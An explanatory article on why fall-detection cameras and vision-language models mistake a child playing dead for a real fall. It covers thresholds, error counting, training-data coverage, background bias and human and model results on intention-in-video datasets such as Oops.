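# Why machine vision can mistake playing for falling

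## What happens when a vision system takes playing for falling?

Fall detection systems use cameras or other sensors to notice when a person has fallen and call for help. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of fall videos with a label for every frame, cites World Health Organization figures of about 684,000 deaths from falls a year and more than 37 million falls that need medical care. Most recent camera systems learn to detect falls from example videos instead of written rules. These systems confuse falls with other things people do on the floor, including playing.

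Suppose a six-year-old girl is playing a game in the living room and pretends to die, throwing herself onto the carpet and lying still. A camera on the bookshelf films her, and the system messages her father that someone has fallen. On another day, her grandfather collapses in the same room. He slides down the front of the sofa onto the carpet and cannot get up. The system labels him as lying down and sends no message.

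In both cases a person goes to the floor and stays there. The difference is whether they meant to go down and could get up again. Schneider and colleagues include this difference in their labels. They define a fall as an uncontrolled descent and lying down as intentional, and they separate "fallen", the state of a person on the ground after a fall, from "lying", the state of a person who chose to be there. A system that merges fallen with lying either misses people who need help or raises an alarm whenever someone rests. But a camera doesn't record control or intention, so a system has to infer them from movement, posture and surroundings. The definitions also don't establish whether someone needs help, since a girl who trips during a chase and jumps up laughing still counts as having fallen.

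### From frames to an alarm

A typical camera records 20 to 30 frames a second, and the model uses only a fraction of them. Schneider and colleagues use two-second clips of 16 frames, at 7.5 frames per second. For video that developers send to its Gemini models, Google sets a default of one frame per second. It warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate and lets developers choose a higher one. If the girl takes one second to drop, a model receives seven or eight frames of the drop at 7.5 frames per second. At one frame per second, it may receive a frame of her standing and then one of her lying down, with no frames of the drop itself.

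The network next turns the frames into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the clip. Sixteen colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million numbers. The network in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) cuts a clip of this size into 1,568 blocks (8 × 14 × 14), each covering two frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Each layer of such a network combines the blocks with one another, so that a block showing a hand comes to carry information about the floor beneath it and where the hand was a moment before. Schneider and colleagues average the output of a similar network, introduced in *VideoMAE* (2022), over all blocks to get 768 numbers per clip. Every later step uses only the representation, so if a controlled and an uncontrolled descent produce nearly the same list, they will get nearly the same scores.

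The last layer computes a raw score for each label, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the result by the total over all labels. If there were only three labels and the girl's clip had raw scores of 2 for "fall", 1 for "lie down" and 0 for "jump", the shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula always divides 100% among the available labels, even if the clip shows a dog asleep on the carpet.

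A system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating how likely something is from the practical problem of deciding what to do about it. The threshold is often 50% by default, which, according to the guide, suits few real uses. A much lower threshold may be right where a miss is worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

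If the grandfather's clip gets 40% for "fall", a system with a threshold of 50% raises an alarm for the girl but not for him. At 35% it raises an alarm for both, and at 70% for neither. No threshold would raise an alarm only for the grandfather, because the model wrongly scored the girl's clip higher than his.

Many systems add a step between detecting a fall and calling for help. The robot in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026), which has four legs and is meant to watch over older adults, first starts a 60-second check that the person can end by saying "okay" or pressing a button. The designers expect dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa to set off such checks and concede that someone asleep may not hear the question, in which case the robot goes into its emergency mode. The same could happen if a child playing dead doesn't answer.

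### How the weights come about

The weights that turn pixels into a representation, and the representation into scores, start out close to random, and training adjusts them. Video models, such as VideoMAE, are often trained in two stages. In the first, the network receives clips with most of their blocks masked and learns to fill in what is missing, which requires no labels. In the second, called fine-tuning, it receives clips with labels that human annotators chose.

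For each labelled clip, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the share that the correct label received. If the girl's clip were in the training set under "lie down", its 24% share would give a loss of about 1.4, while a 90% share would give about 0.1. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Because the procedure doesn't refer to intention or control, the system can learn to rely on any feature of the clips that lowers the loss. This includes surface features, which are visible properties that often accompany a behaviour without defining it, such as a body on the floor in the case of falling. In a milder example from home cameras, Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* says that a camera may mistake a person who crawls on the ground for a pet.

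A network of this kind is a classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of labels, however detailed that list is. OmniFall has sixteen labels, including "fall", "lie down", "jump" and a catch-all "other", but none for play. *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset* (2020) draws on a much more detailed list, with entries such as "falling off chair", "faceplanting" and "gymnastics tumbling".

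A vision-language model (VLM) differs in its output, because it answers in words. It has learned from images or video together with text. It converts the frames into tokens, the units that a language model processes (66 or 258 per frame in Gemini, depending on the resolution setting), and composes its answer piece by piece from these and the words of the question. Consumer products already show the change. Where a home camera used to report "activity or animal detected", Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives "dog barking and digging in garden" as the kind of description that owners may now get. A VLM could in principle report that a girl is playing dead on the carpet, and do so zero-shot, without any training examples for the task.

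The wording of the request then does much of what the fixed list and the threshold did. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) describes a complete system of this type in one home. Movement and sound wake the system, which cuts a clip starting three seconds before the trigger and sends it to Gemini with a short instruction. The instruction tells the model to report a fall only if it is "very certain" that an upright person collapsed onto the floor, and not to count anyone who merely drops out of view. A fixed rule then cancels any fall that ends on furniture. If a fall remains, a voice in the room asks whether the person is okay. "Very certain" acts as a high threshold here, but nobody can tell what percentage it stands for. If the frames or the representation don't capture the difference between playing and collapsing, the model can still use its richer vocabulary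 to describe the wrong one fluently.

### What the training data contain

The training distribution is the range of situations, in their proportions, from which a model's training examples came. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines new data as in-distribution if inputs X and labels Y occur together with the same probability, P(X, Y), in use as in training, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. People also call a single input, or a kind of input, OOD if the training distribution rarely or never contains it, and this looser sense is more useful for fall detection.

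In a covariate shift, an input is out-of-distribution because it looks unfamiliar, although its label is a known one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night, and *OODBench* (2026) describes the same mismatch for VLMs. The grandfather's slow slide down a sofa is a covariate shift if all the falls in the training set were staged by healthy adults dropping onto a mat, because the training set included the label "fall" but no falls like his. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that had no label in training, as the girl's game would for a system trained only on "fall", "walk" and "sit".

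Coverage is how far the training data include the situations, and combinations of situations, that will occur when the system is in use. Combinations are harder to cover. A dataset may include thousands of children, living rooms and falls, but no child dropping to a living-room floor for fun.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a detector judges 1,000 clips, of which 20 show a real fall. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* and most textbooks call a table that counts the clips by whether a fall happened and whether the detector reported one a confusion matrix.

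| | Fall | No fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real falls that the detector reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-falls for which it raises no alarm, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Even so, only 16 of the 65 alarms are right, about 25%, because non-falls outnumber falls so heavily that a 5% error rate among them produces 49 false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of alarms that are right, so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 49 + 4), or 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

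A higher threshold reduces both true and false alarms. If it left 12 true alarms and 9 false ones, specificity would rise to 99% and F1 to 58.5, while sensitivity would fall to 60%. F1 does not account for the harm caused by a missed fall, so it would improve considerably even though the detector would miss eight people on the floor instead of four.

A fall detector in continuous use judges a very large number of non-falls. *TaFall* (2026), which presents a fall detector for thermal cameras, notes that a false-alarm rate of even 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. For example, a system that judges one clip a minute judges 1,440 a day, and 2% of those is about 29.

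An average can also hide how often a system mistakes playing for falling. If 40 of the 980 non-falls are clips of children tumbling in play, and 36 of the 49 false alarms come from those clips, specificity is still 95% over all non-falls but only 10% on the tumbling children. A test set without such clips would have put specificity near 99%, and the family with the six-year-old would have discovered the problem through false alerts on their phones.

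### Where the error can enter

The wrong message about the girl can have its origin at several points in the chain, and from the outside they look alike.

The clip may not show enough to tell playing from falling. The camera may have been behind the sofa, or the sampled frames may have skipped the second in which she bent her knees and put out her hands. In that case, a person looking at the same frames could not tell either.

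The input may contain enough information to tell playing from falling, but the model may have learned the wrong cue, so that a body on a carpet is enough to produce a high fall score. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for such decision rules, which do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

The training data may have lacked examples of people descending rapidly in play. If every rapid descent in the training set was a fall, then classifying every rapid descent as a fall was correct for that data.

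The labels may have been ambiguous, meaning that competent annotators given the same clip and instructions would choose different ones. When a child turns a stumble into a roll, one annotator labels it "fall" and another labels it "other", and the network is trained to treat both labels as correct.

Or the model may have ranked the clips sensibly, scoring the girl's clip at 40% and real falls well above that, but someone set the threshold at 35%, so the system counted her playing as a fall.

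These causes can act together, and one often hides another. At one frame per second, a model may receive only an image of a girl standing and then one of her lying down. If its training set also contained no games, raising the frame rate alone will change little, because nothing in training led the network to develop weights that respond to bent knees and outstretched hands. Adding clips of children at play will not help much either if the sampling still drops the frames in which the knees bend.

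## Can the difference between playing and falling be seen in a video?

Often it can, depending on what the clip includes. Someone who watches the girl's whole game from the doorway will have little trouble telling it from a fall. The same person may have to guess if shown only a two-second clip of her dropping behind the sofa.

### Irreducible error

Suppose a camera films a child dropping out of view behind a sofa 1,000 times. The child is playing in 900 of the clips and has fallen in the other 100, but the clips all look alike. A model can do no better than label every clip "playing", which is wrong 10% of the time. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the irreducible error, or Bayes error. For any clip x, the best prediction is the most probable label y, so the lowest achievable error rate is the average of 1 − max P(y | x) over all clips. This rate doesn't depend on the model, so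 a larger network or more training videos can't lower it.

A different input can lower the error floor. Suppose the camera also records sound, and someone laughs in 870 of the 900 games and in 10 of the 100 falls. A model that answers "playing" when it detects laughter and "fall" otherwise is wrong about 10 falls and 30 games, or 4% of the clips. Dropping frames or compressing a clip into a representation can raise the floor or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

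Nobody can calculate the irreducible error for real home video, because nobody knows the probabilities. But the error rate of any judge is an upper limit on it. If people label 90% of a set of clips correctly, the irreducible error for those clips is at most 10%, and a model that gets 30% wrong is failing to use information in the clips. For this reason, studies of intention in video usually compare models with people.

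### The visible evidence

Speed is an obvious cue. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, note that someone who sits down at a leisurely pace appears to do so on purpose, while someone who drops suddenly into a seat appears to have had an accident. In the living room, though, speed would suggest the wrong answer in both cases, because the girl throws herself down in play and her grandfather slides down slowly by accident.

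Control over the descent is a better cue but harder to see. The girl bends her knees before she drops and picks a clear patch of carpet. Arm movements help less than one might expect, since people put out their hands both when they trip and when they lower themselves on purpose. The difference is mostly whether the hands go out before or after the person loses balance, and that sequence takes a fraction of a second.

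Other evidence comes from before and after the person goes down. The girl was chasing her brother with a toy sword, and she will get up when the game ends. Her brother cheers, whereas he would run for help if his grandfather collapsed. Each of these cues can be missing. The camera can't see a face pressed into the carpet, a person alone has nobody to react, and a child playing dead is trying to look like someone who can't get up.

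A single frame shows posture, faces and the room, but not speed, the order of events or what happened before and after. Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for one VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, in *A3Bench*, a set of multiple-choice questions about aggression in short videos. The model answered 25.1% of the questions correctly with no video, 40.9% with one frame from the middle of the clip, and 51.3% with sixteen frames. A single frame therefore gave most of the gain. Additional frames clearly helped, although the model did slightly worse with eight than with four.

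### The Oops dataset

Epstein and colleagues built the Oops dataset from "fail" compilations on YouTube, which collect amateur recordings of people tripping, crashing and dropping things. It has 20,338 clips totaling more than 50 hours, with a median length of 7.6 seconds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job market, watched the whole test set and part of the training set and marked when the action stopped being intentional. Three workers marked each clip, and their marks were usually about half a second apart. Other researchers later picked out the falls among these clips to test fall detectors.

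Epstein and colleagues set three tasks. In classification, a model has to label the action in a one-second window as intentional, unintentional or in transition between the two. In localisation, it has to find the moment in a clip when the action goes wrong. In anticipation, it has to predict the label 1.5 seconds ahead.

The best model in all three tasks was trained on Kinetics, a dataset of more than 600,000 labelled action clips, before it was trained on Oops. It placed the onset within one second of a worker's mark in 75.9% of clips. To measure human consistency, a fourth worker also marked the test clips and came within one second in 88.0% of them. Within a quarter of a second, the figures were 46.7% for the model and 62.1% for the worker. One second is a generous margin because it allows a two-second target in a clip that typically lasts 7.6 seconds. Random guesses therefore succeeded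 in 25.9% of clips, and always choosing the middle of the clip succeeded in 53.1%.

The same model labeled 64.0% of one-second windows correctly, compared with 33.3% by chance. It mislabeled 27.6% of the windows showing intentional action as unintentional, and 23.3% of those showing unintentional action as intentional. On the anticipation task, it was correct 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

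A model that received only the amount of motion in each window got 44.0% of the labels right, so vigorous movement is a weak sign of an accident. An action's speed relative to its normal pace was more useful. Epstein and colleagues trained one network on unlabelled clips to identify which of four speeds a video was playing at, which requires it to learn how long ordinary actions take. With a small amount of labelled data added, this network found the onset within one second in 65.3% of clips. The figure was 52.0% for a network trained to predict a missing stretch of video and 43.3% for one trained to put shuffled pieces in order.

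The models had the most trouble when the cause was outside the person, such as ice underfoot or a bird swooping in. They also did comparatively badly when the person's own view was limited.

Epstein and colleagues chose their clips in a way that raises the measured agreement among workers above what it would be for home video in general. They removed every clip in which most workers saw no failure, and every clip in which the failure came at the very beginning or end. They would probably have removed a video of a child who flings herself down as a joke, along with many clips that divided the workers. Every remaining clip contains a mishap, so a model only has to find when the action goes wrong. A fall detector watching the girl's game has to decide whether anything goes wrong at all.

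### People as the standard

The 88% measures agreement between observers. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they had meant to do, so if a stuntman fooled all four workers, their shared mistake would be treated as the correct answer.

It is reasonable to trust observers up to a point, because people start reading intentions very early. Epstein and colleagues cite experiments by the developmental psychologist Amanda Woodward showing that children learn to recognise intentional action in their first year, and other work in which infants understood what someone was trying to do even though the attempt failed.

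Adults can nevertheless judge the same footage differently depending on its playback speed. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 participants, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in professional American football. Viewers who watched in slow motion could see the action as more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act.

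Later results from sport are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees tended to choose more severe sanctions after slow-motion clips. However, Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found no consistent bias. They point out that the earlier football experiment used a single tackle and non-expert online participants. They instead showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials. The officials judged 53.8% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that was not statistically significant. In slow motion, they distinguished more sharply between incidents, judging those that had earned a yellow card less severely and those that had earned a red card more severely.

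Experts with many examples may thus avoid a bias that affects lay viewers. Dataset annotators are usually lay viewers, and they can often replay a clip or view it frame by frame. An annotator who views a child's stumble this way could see more control in it than there was.

### Later work on the same clips

A one-second window leaves out most of what happened before and after. Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, built a model that first processes each one-second window of an Oops clip and then relates the windows to one another. It labelled 77.9% of windows correctly, compared with 64.0% for the earlier model. Some of this gain may come from the dataset's structure. Every clip runs from intentional to unintentional action, so a model that receives the surrounding windows can partly infer a label from the window's place in the sequence. The new model was slightly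 worse than the earlier one at locating, to within one second, when the unintentional action began (72.4% against 75.9%).

*Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) goes beyond identifying the moment of failure. Its dataset, W-Oops, labels each of 2,100 clips with what the person was trying to do, from a list of 44 goals, and what went wrong, from a list of 30 mishaps. In one clip, a man swings a bat at a ball and lands on his face. Action-recognition models of the time labelled the whole scene "faceplant", omitting his attempt to hit the ball. The best model in the study scored 52.6 out of 100 for goals and 41.1 for mishaps, where chance was about 3 for each. Knowing the goal narrowed down the mishap but didn't determine it. As with Oops, difficult cases were excluded, because the person who checked the labels could discard clips with ambiguous goals.

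*SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method for finding the moment when a video stops going as expected. A VLM writes several guesses about what will happen next, and the method scores each new frame by how much it changes their probabilities. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all guesses of P(after) × log(P(after) / P(before)). If a frame moves "she sits down" from 80% to 10% and "she falls" from 20% to 90%, the score is about 1.15, and if it changes nothing, the score is 0. The frame with the highest score marks the predicted onset.

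| Method | Onset within 1 s | Onset within 0.25 s | Label of a one-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth human worker | 88.0% | 62.1% | not measured |
| Kinetics model, Epstein and colleagues | 75.9% | 46.7% | 64.0% |
| Epstein and Vondrick | 72.4% | 39.9% | 77.9% |
| SPIKE-RL, Ravi and colleagues | 69.1% | 62.9% | not measured |
| Amount of motion | 50.7% | 23.1% | 44.0% |
| Chance | 25.9% | 6.8% | 33.3% |

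SPIKE-RL is as accurate as people at finding the onset to within a quarter of a second, but less accurate when the margin is one second. Widening the margin raises people's accuracy by 26 percentage points and the model's by only 6. People's misses are mostly small, whereas the model usually either finds the onset or picks a different part of the clip. Accuracy also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM underlying SPIKE-RL, found the onset within one second in only 9.6% of clips when Ravi and colleagues simply had it rate how surprising each frame was.

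Surprising events can also be deliberate. Ravi and colleagues tried the method on 48 clips of the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, using the laughter track to mark the surprising moments. The method located these moments to within one second 78.7% of the time, even though an actor performed the mishaps on purpose. It would probably also react to a girl who pretends to drop dead during a game.

### What the beginning and end reveal

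*Black Swan (2024)* divides 1,655 clips from the Oops test set into a beginning, a middle with the unexpected event, and an end. One task tests how much a model can work out without seeing the middle. The model receives the beginning and end and picks one of three descriptions of what happened between them. In another task, it receives the whole clip and decides whether a statement about the event is true.

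A human expert who saw only the beginning and end of each clip chose the right description 90.0% of the time, and the best model, GPT-4o, did so 65.1% of the time. What happens before and after an event therefore provides a good deal of information about it, at least for someone choosing among three options. With the whole clip, the expert judged 92.0% of the statements correctly and GPT-4o only 60.1%, where guessing would give about half. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying at a woman. The models still accepted a statement that he hit her when they had the full video.

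Perception accounted for some of the models' difficulty. When the researchers gave LLaVA-Video, an open model, human-written descriptions of the beginning and end, its accuracy on a sample of questions rose from 58.6% to 65.0%. Adding a written comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%. The models in this study date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

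*Black Swan*'s method of collecting descriptions also shows where people fail. Annotators guessed what happened in the middle of each clip from the rest of it, then watched the middle and crossed out their wrong guesses. For some clips, every guess was wrong. GPT-4o answered 57.0% of the questions about these clips correctly, compared with 67.1% for the others. In these clips, the context led people to expect the wrong event, just as a toy sword on the carpet might suggest that the girl was playing when she really did hit her head.

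### Asking models about intentions

Newer models can score higher than people on questions about intention. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on IntentQA, a dataset of videos with five-option multiple-choice questions, such as why a man points at a screen. The model answered 85.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for people.

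That result may not come from the video alone. A language model given the questions and options without any video was right 51.6% of the time, against 20% expected from guessing, so the wording gives away many answers. IntentVLM had also trained on questions from the same dataset and could have learned the question writers' habits. When the models had to answer in their own words, IntentVLM scored 18.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, and a smaller VLM without the extra training scored 19.0. Word overlap is a crude measure, because a correct answer can use different words.

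Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person in the video is neither deceiving anyone nor pursuing an unattainable goal, so that behaviour reliably reflects intention. A child who pretends to die violates this assumption, even though everyone in the room knows it is a game.

Recognising an intention also seems to depend on recognising the movement. A point-light display shows a body only as a few moving dots at its joints, without the face, clothes or room. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models (2025)* found a strong relationship between how well models named the action in these displays and how well they named the intention behind it. A model that can't tell a controlled drop from a collapse is unlikely to identify the person's purpose from movement alone.

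### Play fighting and assault

The same problem arises with two people, when play fighting looks like assault. A shove or a headlock can occur in either, and the difference is whether anyone means harm. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play*, a review of research on play, describes a study in which adults often mistook children's aggression for play fighting and vice versa. Facial expressions and the way the children moved helped the adults tell the two apart. Restraint and role reversal, in which playmates take turns winning, are also signs of play. But a clip of a few seconds may not show role reversal, and both signs become rarer in adolescence.

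People who know the subject well may not do much better. *Experience has a limited effect on humans' ability to predict the outcome* used 54 clips of pairs of children, dogs or macaques, each two to five seconds long and cut ten frames before the two interacted. Participants predicted whether the encounter would be aggressive, playful or neutral. The clips had sound, but those of children had no intelligible speech.

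*A3Bench* gives the most recent figures for models. It has 2,683 clips, 2,234 of them with aggression, and its questions cover what happened, who did it and to whom. Baker and colleagues tested 17 model configurations in their standard eight-frame setting, and the best answered 47.0% of the questions correctly. On average, the models labelled 37% of the victims and 32% of the bystanders as aggressors. Most of the models were small open ones, and the only closed one was GPT-5.1, so stronger models may do better. Thirty-four people who answered 170 of the questions got 83.5% right, which shows that the clips contain much more information than these models used.

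In a separate test, Baker and colleagues asked four of the models to describe how socially appropriate the behaviour in a clip was. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 89.8% of the aggressive clips but only 40.9% of the harmless ones, so it described most of the harmless behaviour as inappropriate. Two other models showed a weaker bias in the same direction, and the fourth was right about 61.0% of the aggressive clips and 65.5% of the harmless ones. The harmless clips were only those in which annotators saw no aggression, so they need not show play fighting, which would presumably be harder to judge. But on the multiple-choice questions, most models did better on the harmless clips than on the aggressive ones. A parent who asks a home camera whether the children are behaving badly may therefore get a different verdict from one who asks what they are doing.

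## Why do models rely on the setting instead of the movement?

Models rely on the setting because it is often a more reliable clue than the movement in the training videos, and training reinforces any feature that lowers the average loss. If most falls in a training set happen indoors and most games outdoors, a carpet predicts "fall" and a lawn predicts "playing". Researchers call this reliance on the scene behind the person "background bias".

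Ordinary video datasets offer models many ways to recognise an action without using the movement. *SemanticMoments* (2026) points out that a cello or a basketball court is often enough to identify the labelled action. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets "tai chi" right because it recognises the park.

### When the setting outweighs the movement

Suppose a training set has 1,000 falls and 1,000 games. 95% of the falls happen indoors and 95% of the games outdoors. The movement is harder to read, because of blur and furniture in the way, and points to the right label in only 90% of clips. If the two clues go wrong independently of each other, the clips divide up like this:

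| Setting and movement | Falls | Games | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, looks like a fall | 855 | 5 | fall |
| Indoors, looks playful | 95 | 45 | fall |
| Outdoors, looks like a fall | 45 | 95 | playing |
| Outdoors, looks playful | 5 | 855 | playing |

When the girl plays dead on the living-room carpet, her clip belongs in the second row, even if the model identifies her movement correctly. The indoor setting is 19 times as likely with a fall as with a game (95% against 5%), and the playful movement is 9 times as likely with a game as with a fall (90% against 10%). The odds are therefore 19 to 9 for "fall", a probability of 68%, so even a model that combines both clues perfectly gives the wrong answer.

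It also gives the wrong answer for every other game in that room. The best answer in the table depends only on the setting, so the model labels all 50 indoor games as falls and all 50 outdoor falls as games. It is still 95% accurate on the 2,000 clips, and a test set with the same proportions would not reveal the problem. The model would favor movement over setting only if movement indicated the correct label in more than 95% of clips.

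Inferring playing or falling from the setting is correct for the training set. It fails in the family's home because they both play and fall indoors, so the room doesn't help distinguish the two. The movement alone would give odds of 9 to 1 for playing.

### Simplicity bias

Real networks may use movement less than this ideal model does, because they tend to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them. This is known as simplicity bias. A carpet is visible in any single frame, but to recognise a controlled drop, a network has to compare the positions of knees and hands across several frames.

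Once a network has learned the simple cue, it gains less from learning the other. In the example, a model that guesses has an average loss of 0.69. Learning the movement alone would lower this by 0.37, to 0.33. But once the model uses the setting, which lowers the loss to 0.20, adding the movement lowers it by only 0.08, to 0.12. The corrections during training shrink too, because the correction to a clip's raw scores is proportional to the share the model still gives to the wrong labels. That share falls from 50% at the start to 5% once the model gives the right label 95% based on the setting alone.

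In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) tested a video network on clips in which software had painted out the person and filled the gap with background. On 32 actions for which frame order matters to human viewers, the network was right 80.9% of the time with the original clips and kept 77.0% of that accuracy without the person. When the person remained and a single colour replaced everything else, it kept only 23.4% of that accuracy. The 23.4% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a person on a plain background looks unlike anything in the training videos.

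The network relied on the setting even for actions that people recognise by movement. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on two groups of 13 actions from another dataset. People find the first group hard to recognise without several frames, but they recognise the second easily even when the frames are out of order. When the person was removed from the videos, the network kept 79.4% of its accuracy on the first group and 65.8% on the second.

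### Different scenes with nearly the same representation

A network can also represent two different situations alike before it chooses a label. Training separates their representations only as far as this lowers the loss. If a girl playing dead and a man who has collapsed are both captioned "a person lying on a carpet", nothing in the captions trains the network to tell them apart. *SemanticMoments* describes a similar problem with movement, where a caption such as "a person walking" fits many different ways of walking.

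The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and that many VLMs have used to process images. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP represents almost identically. They compared the lists of numbers that represent each image using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair counted as "CLIP-blind" if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions.

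Tong and colleagues wrote 300 simple questions about such pairs, including whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Two VLMs built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. Larger CLIP-type models with more training data improved clearly on only two of nine kinds of detail, "color and appearance" and "state and condition".

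A similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between the two lists, so later layers could in principle learn to use the remaining difference. Retraining CLIP itself has had modest effects. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), one of the original CLIP models matched both images to the right descriptions in 12.59% of 135 pairs. An existing retraining method raised this to 17.04%, or six more pairs. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) lists facial expressions and the difference between action and stillness among the things CLIP may miss, and both would help to tell playing from falling.

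Newer models detect small differences much better, but not always as well as people. *OddGridBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot slight differences in features such as colour, rotation and position. The best model scored 68.07%, while people scored 87.47%. Some small models beat much larger ones, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. On a set of basic *HumanSightBench* (2026) questions about small visual differences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0%.

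These tests use still images, but in *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in video. They generated pairs of videos with nearly the same background but different actions or objects, and plotted the representations that the VLM Qwen2.5-VL produced for them. The two groups largely overlapped. But the plot reduces each representation, a long list of numbers, to two dimensions, so groups that overlap there may be separate in the full representation.

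### People on the wrong background

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the person or the setting by showing it videos in which the two suggest different actions. HAT Action Swap is a collection of edited videos that place a person from one clip in the setting of another, so someone might be eating ice cream on a basketball court. A model has relied on the setting if it labels that video as playing basketball, and on the person if it labels it as eating ice cream.

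Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) ran this test on several types of model in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*. Choosing among 400 action labels, CLIP named the person's action in 4.32% of the swapped clips and the background's action in 15.07%. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, got 4.06% and 20.01%. Both received only the middle frame of each clip. Slow-Only, a video classifier that uses several frames, named both more often, with the person's action in 11.71% of clips and the background's in 26.24%. Most answers matched neither, perhaps in part because the edited clips look odd.

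The background had the strongest effect when it was distinctive and nearly always appeared with one action. When the setting came from a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. When it came from a clip of someone playing the clarinet, which people do in many places, CLIP never gave playing the clarinet as the action. A living room is closer to the clarinet case in a general video collection, but it could be as distinctive as a weather map in a fall dataset filmed in two or three rooms.

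Zhou and colleagues also tested InternVL3, a family of VLMs, by asking the models to choose from five options: the person's action, the action the background suggests and three unrelated actions. They gave the other models the same options. The last column below shows a separate test on Mimetics, a set of clips in which people mime actions away from their usual setting.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Correct on Mimetics |
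|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 48.95% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% | 46.84% |
| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% | 57.64% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.29% | 48.84% | 62.83% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.73% | 48.39% | 66.61% |

The larger InternVL3 model chose the person's action more often than the smaller model did, but it still chose the background's action almost as often as the smaller one. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing fewer unrelated options, which fell from about 11% of answers to 6%. The larger model was hardly better at choosing between the person's action and the background's.

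Giving InternVL3 more frames reduced the background errors and raised the share of correct answers. This fits the worked example, where the movement can outweigh the setting only if the movement is clear enough.

Cutting a person out of a clip leaves traces, so the editing may partly explain why models struggle with swapped clips. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using computer animation to show the same movements in an autumn park, a grey city square and a stadium. Models recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well in every setting. Their accuracy on golf and celebrating varied considerably with the setting, and the park also led them to label other movements "golf". Models can therefore recognise a large, unusual movement despite a misleading background, but a child's short drop to the carpet is neither large nor unusual.

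Mimetics also shows why movement alone isn't enough to tell playing from falling. It labels someone who mimes playing the violin as playing the violin. By that standard, the correct label for a girl who mimes a collapse would be "falling", so a model with no background bias could still send her father an alarm.

### Boxing in a library

*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNSCENE, a test that uses unedited YouTube videos. In 719 of them, people do something unusual for the place, such as boxing in a library. The other 601 show places with no people. VLMs made mistakes on both kinds of video, taking the library for a boxing ring and reporting someone skiing or snowboarding on an empty, snow-covered mountain.

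To get a question right, a model had to answer yes to the true label and no to a plausible false one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and always answering yes would never succeed. Of five existing models, the best on empty scenes got 33.61% right, and the best on unusual actions got 44.37% right.

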